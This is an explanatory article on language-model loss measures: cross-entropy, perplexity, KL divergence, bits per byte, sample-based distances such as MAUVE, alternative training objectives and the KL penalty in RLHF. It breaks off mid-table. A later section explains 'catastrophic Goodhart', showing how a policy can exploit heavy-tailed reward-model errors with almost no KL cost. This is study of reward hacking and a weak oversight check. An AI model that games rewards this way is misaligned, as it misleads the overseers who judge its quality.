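# Cross-entropy loss, other measures of distance from the training data, and why fluency scores can be gamed

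## Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and those probabilities add up to 1. Developers train the model on a very large body of real text, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) also call it the language modeling loss in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Research papers often report perplexity and bits per byte as well, which are the same quantity on other scales.

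Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated written English as the output of a source that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols before. He wanted to know how much capacity a telegraph line or telephone channel needs to carry such a message, and he set aside the message's meaning as irrelevant to that engineering problem. He named his measure of the source's uncertainty entropy, and everything below builds on it.

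### The probability of a text, token by token

A model that only ever predicts the next token still assigns a probability to a whole text, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, and the model computes the factors on the right one at a time. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, the text so far is "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and then, with "all" added to the context, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

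Multiplying thousands of such factors gives a number too small to be handy, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal(x) = −log q(x | context)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of a half gives 1 bit and a quarter gives 2. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In the example, "All" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits and "the" has 0.38, so the continuation has a total of 1.56 bits, which is −log₂ 0.34. Surprisal can also be measured for single letters. By Shannon's figures, E has a frequency of about 0.12 in English text and W about 0.02, so a predictor that used only these frequencies would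 record 3.1 bits at each E and 5.6 bits at each W. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 26 letters and a space would record 4.75 bits at every character.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose only three tokens can follow a given context, and their true probabilities p are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A model assigns them probabilities q of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, swapping those of the first and third tokens.

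| Token | True probability p | Model's probability q | Surprisal under p | Surprisal under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Entropy is the average surprisal of the source under its own true probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

Cross-entropy keeps the true probabilities as the weights, since they determine how often each token turns up, but takes the surprisals from the model:

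H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the gap between the two, the extra surprisal due to the model's errors:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits

These bits correspond to actual binary digits. Someone could send a long run of such tokens in binary by writing A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. This code would use 1.5 digits per token on average, the lowest average possible for this source. A code fitted to the model's probabilities would instead give the one-digit codeword to C (C as 0, A as 10, B as 11), and would use an average of 1.75 digits per token on the same text.

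KL divergence is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for t and averaging over p shows that the average of ln(q/p) is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. KL divergence is minus that average, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q equals p everywhere. The order of the two distributions matters. KL(q‖p), which averages over tokens drawn from the model instead of the world, generally differs from KL(p‖q). The two are equal here only because the model's error is a straight swap.

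Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, which undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = 2^(cross-entropy in bits) = e^(cross-entropy in nats)

The model in the example has a perplexity of 2^1.75, or 3.36. A perfect model of the same source would have a perplexity of 2^1.5, or 2.83. A fair die with k sides has perplexity k, so 3.36 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among a little over three equally likely options, though the real options need not be equally likely. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/n, which is the geometric mean of 1/q over the tokens that occurred. Validation perplexity is a model's perplexity on real text that it did not train on. Generative perplexity is a different measurement, in which a second, fixed model scores text written by the model under test.

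### One training step

A training step begins with real text. Given the prefix "So long and thanks for", the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a toy vocabulary of four words, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

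The real text continues with "all", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. The probabilities of the other three words affect the loss only through how much probability they leave for "all".

Next comes the gradient, which tells the training program in which direction to move each logit. Written in terms of the logits u, with c for the token that occurred, the loss is −u_c + ln Σ exp(u_j). The derivative with respect to any one logit is then very simple:

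∂loss/∂u_j = q_j − y_j

Here y_j is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted distribution minus the observed one, which is −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the rest. The training program carries these numbers back through the layers of the network (backpropagation) and shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction. The logit of "all" tends to rise, and the other logits tend to fall in proportion to their tokens' predicted probabilities.

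The program then moves to the next position. The prefix now ends in "all" because that is the next word in the real text, even if the model ranked another word first. Always supplying the true history is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). In practice, the program processes many positions together and averages their losses before updating the weights.

The target at each position is a single token with all the weight on it, but the model still learns probabilities because training averages over many occurrences of a context. As the same context recurs, the average of the target vectors approaches the true distribution p, and the average gradient with respect to the logits approaches q − p, where q is the model's distribution. In the three-token example, where A follows half of the time, the average gradient approaches −0.25, 0 and 0.25 for the three tokens. It is zero only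 when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

### Why the loss has a floor

For real text nobody knows p. What exists is the text itself, which researchers treat as a sample from p, and the average surprisal over a long held-out text is an estimate of the cross-entropy. Write X for a context and Y for the token that follows it. The expected loss of a model then splits in the same way as the toy example did, averaged over contexts:

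L(q) = H(Y | X) + E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X) ) ]

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the first term the irreducible loss and the second the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same identity and defines the floor as the loss of a perfect predictor. Such a predictor would return the true conditional probabilities, so its divergence would be zero in every context and its loss would be H(Y | X). The divergence depends on both the model and the data. The entropy is a property of the data alone, so training cannot reduce it, and it stays above zero because people do not write in a way that makes each next word certain.

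The floor depends on how much context a model gets, since a longer context can only lower the average uncertainty about what follows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) breaks the loss down into the improvement from each additional token of context. With no context, the best possible loss is the entropy of the token frequencies, and the paper's models come close to it early in training.

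The bound also applies only to text the model was not trained on. A large model trained on the same documents many times can memorize them, and its loss on those documents can then drop below the entropy of the source that produced them. The validation loss, which is measured on text held back from training, is therefore the figure to watch.

The entropy of natural text is unknown, so any stated value for the floor is an estimate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits) for recent web pages, and refitted their curves for floors between 0.260 and 0.334 to see how much their results depended on this choice. That range is wide enough to make subtracting the floor from a measured loss imprecise.

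Comparing two models does not require subtracting it. If both predict the same text, cut into the same tokens, with the same context available, then the entropy term is identical for both and cancels:

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = E[KL(p‖q₁)] − E[KL(p‖q₂)]

A difference in validation loss therefore estimates only a difference in KL divergence. Suppose a second model of the three-token source gives each token a probability of one third. Its cross-entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and its divergence is 0.085 bits. The first model, which swapped two tokens, did worse, with a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits and a divergence of 0.25 bits. Both measures differ by 0.165 bits between the models, but the percentage changes are not the same. Going from the first model to the second cuts the loss by 9% and the divergence by about two thirds, so a small relative fall in loss can be a large relative fall in error if the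 loss is already near its floor.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

The condition that both models cut the text into the same tokens matters because developers choose different tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a model reads. Suppose a 1,000-byte passage has a total surprisal of 1,000 bits under each of two models. The first model's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, which makes 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. The second cuts it into 200 tokens, which makes 5 bits per token and a perplexity of 32. The second perplexity is twice the first, even though both models gave the passage the same probability. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer.

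*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that vocabulary size alone can determine which model has the lowest loss per token. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the V tokens of its vocabulary, so its loss per token is about log V. Among untrained models, the one with the smallest vocabulary therefore scores best, although none of them has learned anything.

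The usual repair is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text, and not by the number of tokens. The conversion from a per-token loss L in nats, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2

Both models in the example come out at 1.0. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou, Guo and colleagues, 2019) justified this kind of conversion on the grounds that a test text contains the same amount of information however it is segmented. To compare models that read single bytes with older models that read whole words, the paper converted in the other direction, from bits per byte to perplexity per word, by raising 2 to the power of bits per byte times bytes per word. At 6 bytes per word, 1 bit per byte corresponds to a perplexity of 64 per word. Word-level and byte-level perplexity are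 still used alongside bits per byte, and the evaluation library lm-eval, described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf, Sutawika and colleagues, 2024), reports all three.

With bytes as the denominator, the argument about differences also works across tokenizers. The entropy per byte is the same for every model evaluated on the same text, so a gap in bits per byte is again a gap in divergence, now between combinations of tokenizer and model. A sentence can usually be split into tokens in several ways, but the tokenizer produces only one, and the model gives some probability to the others. The calculation misses that probability, as *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains, and summing over every possible split is not feasible. The calculation therefore slightly understates the probability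 the model gives to the sentence.

Researchers disagree about whether the repair makes the measure neutral between tokenizers. Biderman and colleagues call it tokenization-agnostic, as do many other papers. Schaeffer and Koyejo applied their test with untrained models to bits per byte and found that the models still score differently. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The untrained models did best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, about 117,000 on Russian and only 504 on Hindi. Byte-pair encoding, the common method for building a vocabulary, learns from data which sequences of bytes are frequent and merges them into single tokens, so even an untrained model that spreads probability evenly over that vocabulary favours ordinary text. With a tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of fixed length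 and learns nothing from data, every untrained model gets exactly 8 bits per byte.

They also prove that this is unavoidable. When two untrained systems make different predictions, no measure can rank only the true distribution best, give equal scores to systems that make equal predictions, and also score those two systems the same. Bits per byte has the first two properties. Those are the right ones for measuring how closely a complete system fits a text, and the head start from the tokenizer is part of that fit. Measuring how much the network itself has learned requires a different subtraction.

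A figure in bits per byte also depends on the text it is measured on, because different mixtures of text have different entropies. *Byte Language Models* reports it for 18,523 held-out documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles.

### Proper scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if stating the true distribution always earns a strictly better expected score than stating any other. Log loss, another name for the surprisal of the outcome, is strictly proper, as Schaeffer and Koyejo note. This follows because KL divergence is zero only when the stated distribution q equals the true distribution p.

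Other natural-looking rules lack this property. For example, a rule could score a forecaster by the probability given to whatever occurred. For the source with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, an honest forecast would score 0.375 on average, while putting everything on A would score 0.5, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under log loss, the exaggerated forecast has an infinite expected loss because it gives zero probability to B and C, which sometimes occur. A milder exaggeration of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.82 bits, compared with 1.5 for the honest forecast. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the top-ranked option is right, is not strictly proper either, because it depends only on which option ranks first. A forecaster who gives A 0.5 and one who gives it 0.9 get the same accuracy.

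A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% come next. The model that swapped A and C is badly calibrated because it gives a probability of 50% to a token that occurs 25% of the time.

A calibrated model can still miss information in the context. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and a certain token follows the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. A model that cannot tell the contexts apart and gives the token 70% in both is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is 0.88 bits, while a model that could tell them apart would reach 0.73. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues take the extreme case of a model that ignores context and always predicts the overall token frequencies, which is also calibrated. They show that a fully calibrated model's reducible loss consists entirely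 of the information about the next token that is in the context but that the predictions fail to capture. If the model is not calibrated, there is additional loss from stating the wrong probabilities.

That second component looks small in the models they tested. Recalibrating the probabilities of 45 publicly released checkpoints (saved states of models such as Pythia and Qwen) reduced the loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%. For their own small models, which predict single characters, the gain was under 1% of the estimated reducible loss.

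### From probabilities to text

To write text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up about 8 times in 100. Temperature is a number that the program divides the logits by before the softmax. In the toy vocabulary above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

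A base model is a model trained only to predict text, using the training step described here. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss, and then on people's preferences between responses, often by reinforcement learning.

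## Other ways to measure how far a model is from its training data

Validation loss combines all of a model's errors into one number. Subtracting the entropy of the data from this loss gives KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of real text and q is the model's distribution. KL divergence is one of several ways to measure how far apart two distributions are, and another measure can rank two models in the opposite order.

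Suppose only four texts are possible. Two are common and valid, one is valid but rare, and one is invalid, meaning nobody ever writes it.

| | Common text 1 | Common text 2 | Rare valid text | Invalid text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (p) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |

Model A writes nonsense 18% of the time. Model B gives the rare text a probability of about one in a billion, so it practically never writes it, but it makes no other serious mistake. (Its first two probabilities are very slightly below 0.5, so that the row adds up to 1.)

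### Forward and reversed KL divergence

KL(p‖q), often called the forward KL divergence, averages log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] over the texts, weighting each text by how often it occurs in the data.

For model A, the two common texts contribute 0.98 × log₂(0.49 / 0.40), or 0.287 bits. The rare text contributes nothing because A gives it the correct probability. The invalid text has a weight of zero, so the probability A gives it affects the sum only by lowering the probabilities of the common texts. For model B, the rare text alone contributes 0.02 × log₂(0.02 / 2⁻³⁰), or 0.487 bits. B slightly overestimates the common texts, which subtracts 0.029 bits and leaves a total of 0.459 bits.

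Model A therefore has the lower divergence. Cross-entropy adds the entropy of the data, 1.12 bits, to each model's divergence, so A also has the lower cross-entropy (1.41 bits against 1.58) and the lower perplexity (2.65 against 2.99). Someone choosing between the models by validation loss would pick A, even though it writes nonsense.

The reversed KL divergence weights each text by how often the model writes it:

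KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

The reversed divergence for B is log₂(0.5 / 0.49), or 0.03 bits. For A it is infinite, because A gives a probability of 0.18 to a text whose true probability is zero. The infinite value should not be taken too literally, because the softmax gives every token some probability, so any real language model has an infinite reversed divergence from data that exclude some text. If the invalid text had a true probability of 2⁻³⁰ instead of zero, A would have a reversed divergence of 4.72 bits and B would still have 0.03.

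Forward KL penalizes a model heavily for leaving out real text and lightly for producing invalid text, and reversed KL does the opposite. If a share m of a model's output is invalid text and the model is otherwise right, its forward divergence is −log₂(1 − m), which is 0.29 bits for 18% and only 1 bit for a half, while its reversed divergence is infinite for any m above zero. If a model leaves out a share m of real text and is otherwise right, its reversed divergence is −log₂(1 − m), or 0.03 bits for 2%, and its forward divergence is infinite. *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard terms "zero-avoiding" for forward KL and "zero-forcing" for reversed KL.

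They also trained small models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Each word depended only on the word before it, with probabilities taken from counts of word pairs in web text. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the model trained on reversed KL put about 24 times less probability on word pairs that never occur than the model trained on forward KL, but it was much further from the true distribution overall.

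### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation (TV) is 0.18 for A and 0.02 for B, so it ranks B first. If someone is shown one text, equally likely to come from the data or from the model, and has to guess which, the best possible strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 59% for A and 51% for B. Total variation depends on differences between probabilities and not on their ratios, so it hardly matters whether B gives the rare text a probability of one in a billion or zero. This makes the measure robust to stray errors in the data, but a model could omit every text in a language that makes up 0.5% of the data and add only 0.005 to its distance.

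Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average of the two distributions is positive wherever either one is, so the result is always finite, and it never exceeds 1 bit. It reflects both training data the model omits and text the model invents. A scores 0.097 bits and B scores 0.010.

Computing these two measures exactly requires p(x), the true probability of each text. The table gives p(x) for the four-text example, but nobody knows it for real language.

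### Distances computed from samples

Some measures need only a pile of real texts and a pile of generated ones. This also makes them usable for systems that can produce text but cannot easily compute its probability. Write X and X′ for two independent samples from the data, and Y and Y′ for two from the model. Energy distance compares the average distance between the piles with the average distances within them:

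ED = 2 E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

Here d is any suitable distance between two texts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same form, with a similarity function k, called a kernel, in place of the distance:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

In the simplest version, d is 1 for different texts and 0 for identical ones, and k is the reverse. Both formulas then reduce to Σ (p(x) − q(x))², which is 0.0486 for A and 0.0006 for B. This version is useless for real documents because two long samples are almost never identical, so almost every pair would be equally far apart. Researchers therefore compare features of the texts. For example, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) computed energy distance on handcrafted features of entities and discourse, and MMD on each text's sequences of three to five characters.

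MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced, summarizes both directions of KL in one score. To avoid infinite values, it compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

( exp[−c KL(q‖r)], exp[−c KL(p‖r)] )

The first coordinate falls as the model writes more text that people would not write, and the second falls as it omits more of what people do write. MAUVE is the area under the curve and equals 1 only when the distributions are identical. With the KL terms in nats and the scaling constant c set to 5, as in Franca and Tong's benchmark, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.995.

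To estimate the curve from samples, a program first passes each text through an encoder, a language model that turns the text into a list of numbers. It then sorts the texts into clusters by those numbers, counts how many real and generated texts fall into each cluster, and calculates the KL terms from these counts. In the calculation for A and B, each of the four texts is its own cluster.

| Measure | What it requires | Model A | Model B | Closer to the data |
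|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Real samples and the model's probabilities; also the data's entropy for an absolute value | 0.287 bits | 0.459 bits | A |
| Reversed KL | Generated samples, the model's probabilities and the true ones | infinite | 0.03 bits | B |
| Total variation | Both sets of probabilities | 0.18 | 0.02 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon | Both sets of probabilities | 0.097 bits | 0.010 bits | B |
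| Energy distance | Both sets of samples and a distance between texts | 0.0486 | 0.0006 | B |
| Squared MMD | Both sets of samples and a kernel | 0.0486 | 0.0006 | B |
| MAUVE (higher is closer) | Both sets of samples and an encoder | 0.79 | 0.995 | B |

### What an encoder can hide

These results assume that the measure separates all four texts. Suppose instead that an encoder puts the two common texts and the invalid one in the same cluster, perhaps because all three are about the same subject in the same style. The data then give this cluster a probability of 0.98 and the other cluster 0.02. Model A gives them the same probabilities, since 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.98. Every distance computed on the clusters is now zero for A, and its MAUVE score is a perfect 1, although it still produces the invalid text 18% of the time. B's total variation is still 0.02, so A now ranks ahead of B instead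 of behind it.

Grouping texts can hide differences in this way, but it cannot create them. When several texts fall into one cluster, the model's excess probability on one can cancel its shortfall on another, so the difference between the totals is at most the sum of the separate differences. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, which holds for both directions of KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Franca and Tong point out that a distance between features is therefore only a lower bound on the distance between the texts. A large value is evidence of a real difference, but a small value may only mean that the encoder discarded whatever the model got wrong. Energy distance and MMD do not obey the same inequality in general, but they are also zero whenever the features have identical distributions.

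In practice, the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of distance. Franca and Tong ranked 16 text generators using four distances (MAUVE, energy distance, MMD and the Fréchet distance, which compares means and spreads), computed on features from five encoders. With the encoder fixed, the four distances gave nearly the same rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth.

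Sample size also affects the score. Every model in their tests had a higher MAUVE with 128 texts on each side than with 1,024, so a score from a small sample is not a safe lower bound. Zhang and colleagues found that MAUVE also partly reflected differences in the length of the texts and in whether they were cut off. When they compared fragments of equal length, the scores were generally 0.90 or more, and MAUVE separated model text from human text less well.

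A compressor can replace the encoder. Franca and Tong fitted one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then froze both. The extra bits needed to compress new real text with the program fitted to generated text estimate the forward divergence, and swapping real and generated text estimates the reverse divergence. One diffusion model, which produces text by refining many positions at once, needed 0.181 extra bits per byte in the forward direction and 0.050 in the reverse, which suggests that its output left out more of the patterns in real text than it added new ones. However, the compressor looks back at most two and a half bytes, so it can detect unusual spelling and letter patterns but not a paragraph that contradicts itself.

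### Why cross-entropy is still the training loss

Most of these measures rank B above A, as most readers probably would, yet developers train models on cross-entropy because they can estimate its gradient from the text they have:

∇ E_p[−log q(x)] = E_p[−∇ log q(x)]

The expectation on the right is an average over real texts, so a random batch of training data gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning the estimate is correct on average. The calculation doesn't include the true probabilities because common texts are already drawn more often.

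To compute reversed KL, the program would have to generate a text and look up its true probability, which no one knows. Total variation has the same problem. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) compares the gradients for a single training text. The forward KL gradient multiplies the change in the text's probability by 1/q(x), which is about a billion for B's rare text. The total variation gradient uses 1/p(x) instead, which is 50 here, and becomes zero once the model's probability reaches the true one. Total variation therefore makes training much less sensitive to a single bad document, but both the weight and the stopping point depend on the unknown p(x).

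The alternatives are not easy to use even when p is known. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial language of 1,000 words, a model trained directly on Jensen–Shannon divergence had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.302 from the true distribution, while a model trained on forward KL had a lower one, 0.081. The likely reason is that training on the alternative objectives requires sending gradients back through text that the model itself generates, which is hard to do well.

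### Training on other measures

Several groups have built objectives that approximate other measures using only real text. Ji and colleagues' method, TaiLr, works one token at a time. It replaces the unknown distribution of the next token with one that puts all its probability on w, the token that occurred. The total variation distance between this distribution and the model's distribution q is 1 − q(w).

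Minimizing that distance alone would be a mistake, because it amounts to scoring a forecaster by the probability given to whatever occurred, the rule that rewards exaggeration. If each of the four texts is treated as a single token, the true distribution scores 0.481 on average. Model B scores 0.49, and so does a model that always writes common text 1. Ji and colleagues, who were mainly concerned about the variance of the estimate, mixed in the model's own prediction and arrived at this loss:

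loss = −[q(w) / (γ + (1 − γ) q(w))] × log q(w)

Training treats the bracket as a fixed weight. With γ = 0, the weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 0.1, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.87, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. Tokens with very low probability therefore have little effect on training, whether they are errors in the data or rare but correct.

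MixCE adds a reversed cross-entropy, −E_q[log p(x)], to the usual forward one. The true distribution p is also unknown here, so Zhang and colleagues replaced log p with p and rearranged the result into an average over real text. They note that this approximation gives the same rule as TaiLr with γ = 1. The forward cross-entropy keeps the model from concentrating on a few texts. When they trained on the approximate reversed term alone, the output degenerated.

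Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, used earth mover distance, the least total cost of moving probability until one distribution becomes the other. If moving probability between any two different texts costs the same, 1 per unit, this is just total variation. EMO instead makes the cost depend on how similar two tokens are in the model's embeddings, so that replacing "glad" with "happy" is cheap and replacing "cat" with "galaxy" is expensive. Finding the cheapest plan for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens takes too long, so the method minimizes an upper bound:

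EMD(q, p) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ q(i) p(j) C(i, j)

Here C(i, j) is the penalty for moving a unit of probability from token i to token j. When p is spread out, the bound is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the token with the smallest expected penalty, so EMO too combines the bound with cross-entropy.

In one experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on text written by a larger model, GPT-2 Large, which served as the true source and whose probabilities they could compute.

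| Training objective | Perplexity on held-out text | The source's perplexity on generated text | MAUVE (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.1 | 114.5 | 77.5 |
| TaiLr | 73.5 | 95.2 | 77.4 |
| MixCE | 74.4 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| EMO | 74.9 | 55.9 | 83.4 |

The two perplexity columns rank the objectives in opposite orders. The model trained with cross-entropy predicted held-out text best, but its generated text was the least probable under the source. This is the same trade-off as between models A and B. A model can also lower the source's perplexity by writing less varied text, so the MAUVE column is a useful check. EMO clearly improves the MAUVE score, but TaiLr does not.

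TaiLr did better in its own paper, raising BLEU, the standard translation score, from 34.3 to 35.1 on German-to-English and MAUVE from 56 to 65 on story writing. The best setting for stories was a γ of about 0.00001, which noticeably changes a token's weight only when the model gives it a probability of about one in ten thousand or less, so most of the training signal was still plain cross-entropy.

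MixCE has the most direct evidence from readers. On text from Wikipedia, it worsened the validation perplexity of the largest GPT-2 model that Zhang and colleagues tested from 18.2 to 23.4, but improved its MAUVE from 0.75 to 0.95. Human judges preferred its Wikipedia-style text to that of the model fine-tuned on cross-entropy by 135 votes to 85, with 95 ties, and its general web text by 139 to 79. They had no clear preference on stories. These comparisons used plain sampling. When the models sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step, with a carefully chosen cutoff, the two kinds of model scored about equally on the automatic measures. A change in decoding therefore gave much of the same benefit as the new objective.

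EMO also improved performance on other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 75.0 across eight classification and knowledge benchmarks before fine-tuning, 75.4 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with cross-entropy, and 79.0 after the same fine-tuning with EMO.

All the tests on open-ended real text started from pre-trained models. They show that a different objective can usefully adjust a model after pre-training, but not that it could replace cross-entropy from the start. Zhang and colleagues report one obstacle to replacing it, that the best mixing ratio varied between datasets and searching for it during pre-training would take too much computation.

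### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In one common setting, developers do know both distributions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to write responses with a high reward. The reward model makes mistakes, especially on text unlike anything it was trained on. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

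objective = E[reward] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A program estimates the KL term by sampling responses from π and comparing their log-probabilities under the two models. The penalty measures drift from the base model, so it doesn't measure whether either model is right.

This penalty is a reversed KL divergence, with the base model in place of the data. It therefore heavily penalizes responses that the base model would almost never write, but only lightly penalizes leaving out responses that the base model would write. If a model stopped giving half of the base model's responses, by probability, and kept the relative probabilities of the rest the same, the penalty would be only 1 bit per response.

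The penalty also has a blind spot for responses that the base model writes rarely. Suppose it gives a certain response a probability q of one in a million, and training raises this to α = 1% while leaving everything else in proportion. The cost is:

α log₂(α/q) + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α)/(1 − q)] = 0.133 − 0.014 ≈ 0.12 bits

The response has become 10,000 times more common, but the logarithm turns that factor into 13.3 bits, and the 1% weight reduces that to 0.13 bits.

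*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such responses have very high rewards by mistake. The effect depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance is 1/t², one response in a million has a reward above 1,000. Raising those responses to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.12 bits. Even rarer responses can produce the same gain with less divergence. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion responses, and making them occur once in 100,000 also adds about 20, with a divergence of only 0.0002 bits. If the chance instead shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the top one in a million responses have rewards above 13.8, and raising those responses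 to 1% adds only about 0.14.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target there is a model whose average reward exceeds it and whose KL divergence from the base model is as close to zero as desired. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and the true quality of responses is light-tailed, such a model can reach the target without being any better than the base model in true quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty leads to models of arbitrarily high true quality. They acknowledge that the error and true quality are probably not independent in practice.

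Their tests suggest that the two reward models they examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were on the safer side because their rewards appeared light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards for the larger model. The best one was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would have increased the divergence from that model by 13.35 nats (19 bits) and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The penalty works well against this kind of gibberish.

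A KL penalty is much weaker against a bad response that the base model already writes once in a million times. A bounded reward, which Kwa and colleagues mention as a safeguard, limits how much reward training can gain by making that response common, but doing so still adds only 0.12 bits of KL divergence.

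## Why the most probable text is not typical text

The measures so far compare whole distributions, but a model also gives a probability to each single text. For long texts, the most probable text is usually not the best example of what the model learned, because it resembles almost nothing in the training data.

### A coin that lands heads 90% of the time

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it has a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss. Each head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and each tail 3.322 bits, so a run of 100 heads has a surprisal of 15.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 38,000. No other sequence is as probable, since replacing any head with a tail makes the sequence one-ninth as probable. But 100 tosses produce 10 tails on average, and a sequence with exactly 10 tails has a surprisal of 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322, or 46.9 bits, which is also the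 entropy of 100 tosses.

| Tails | Surprisal of each such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of getting one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
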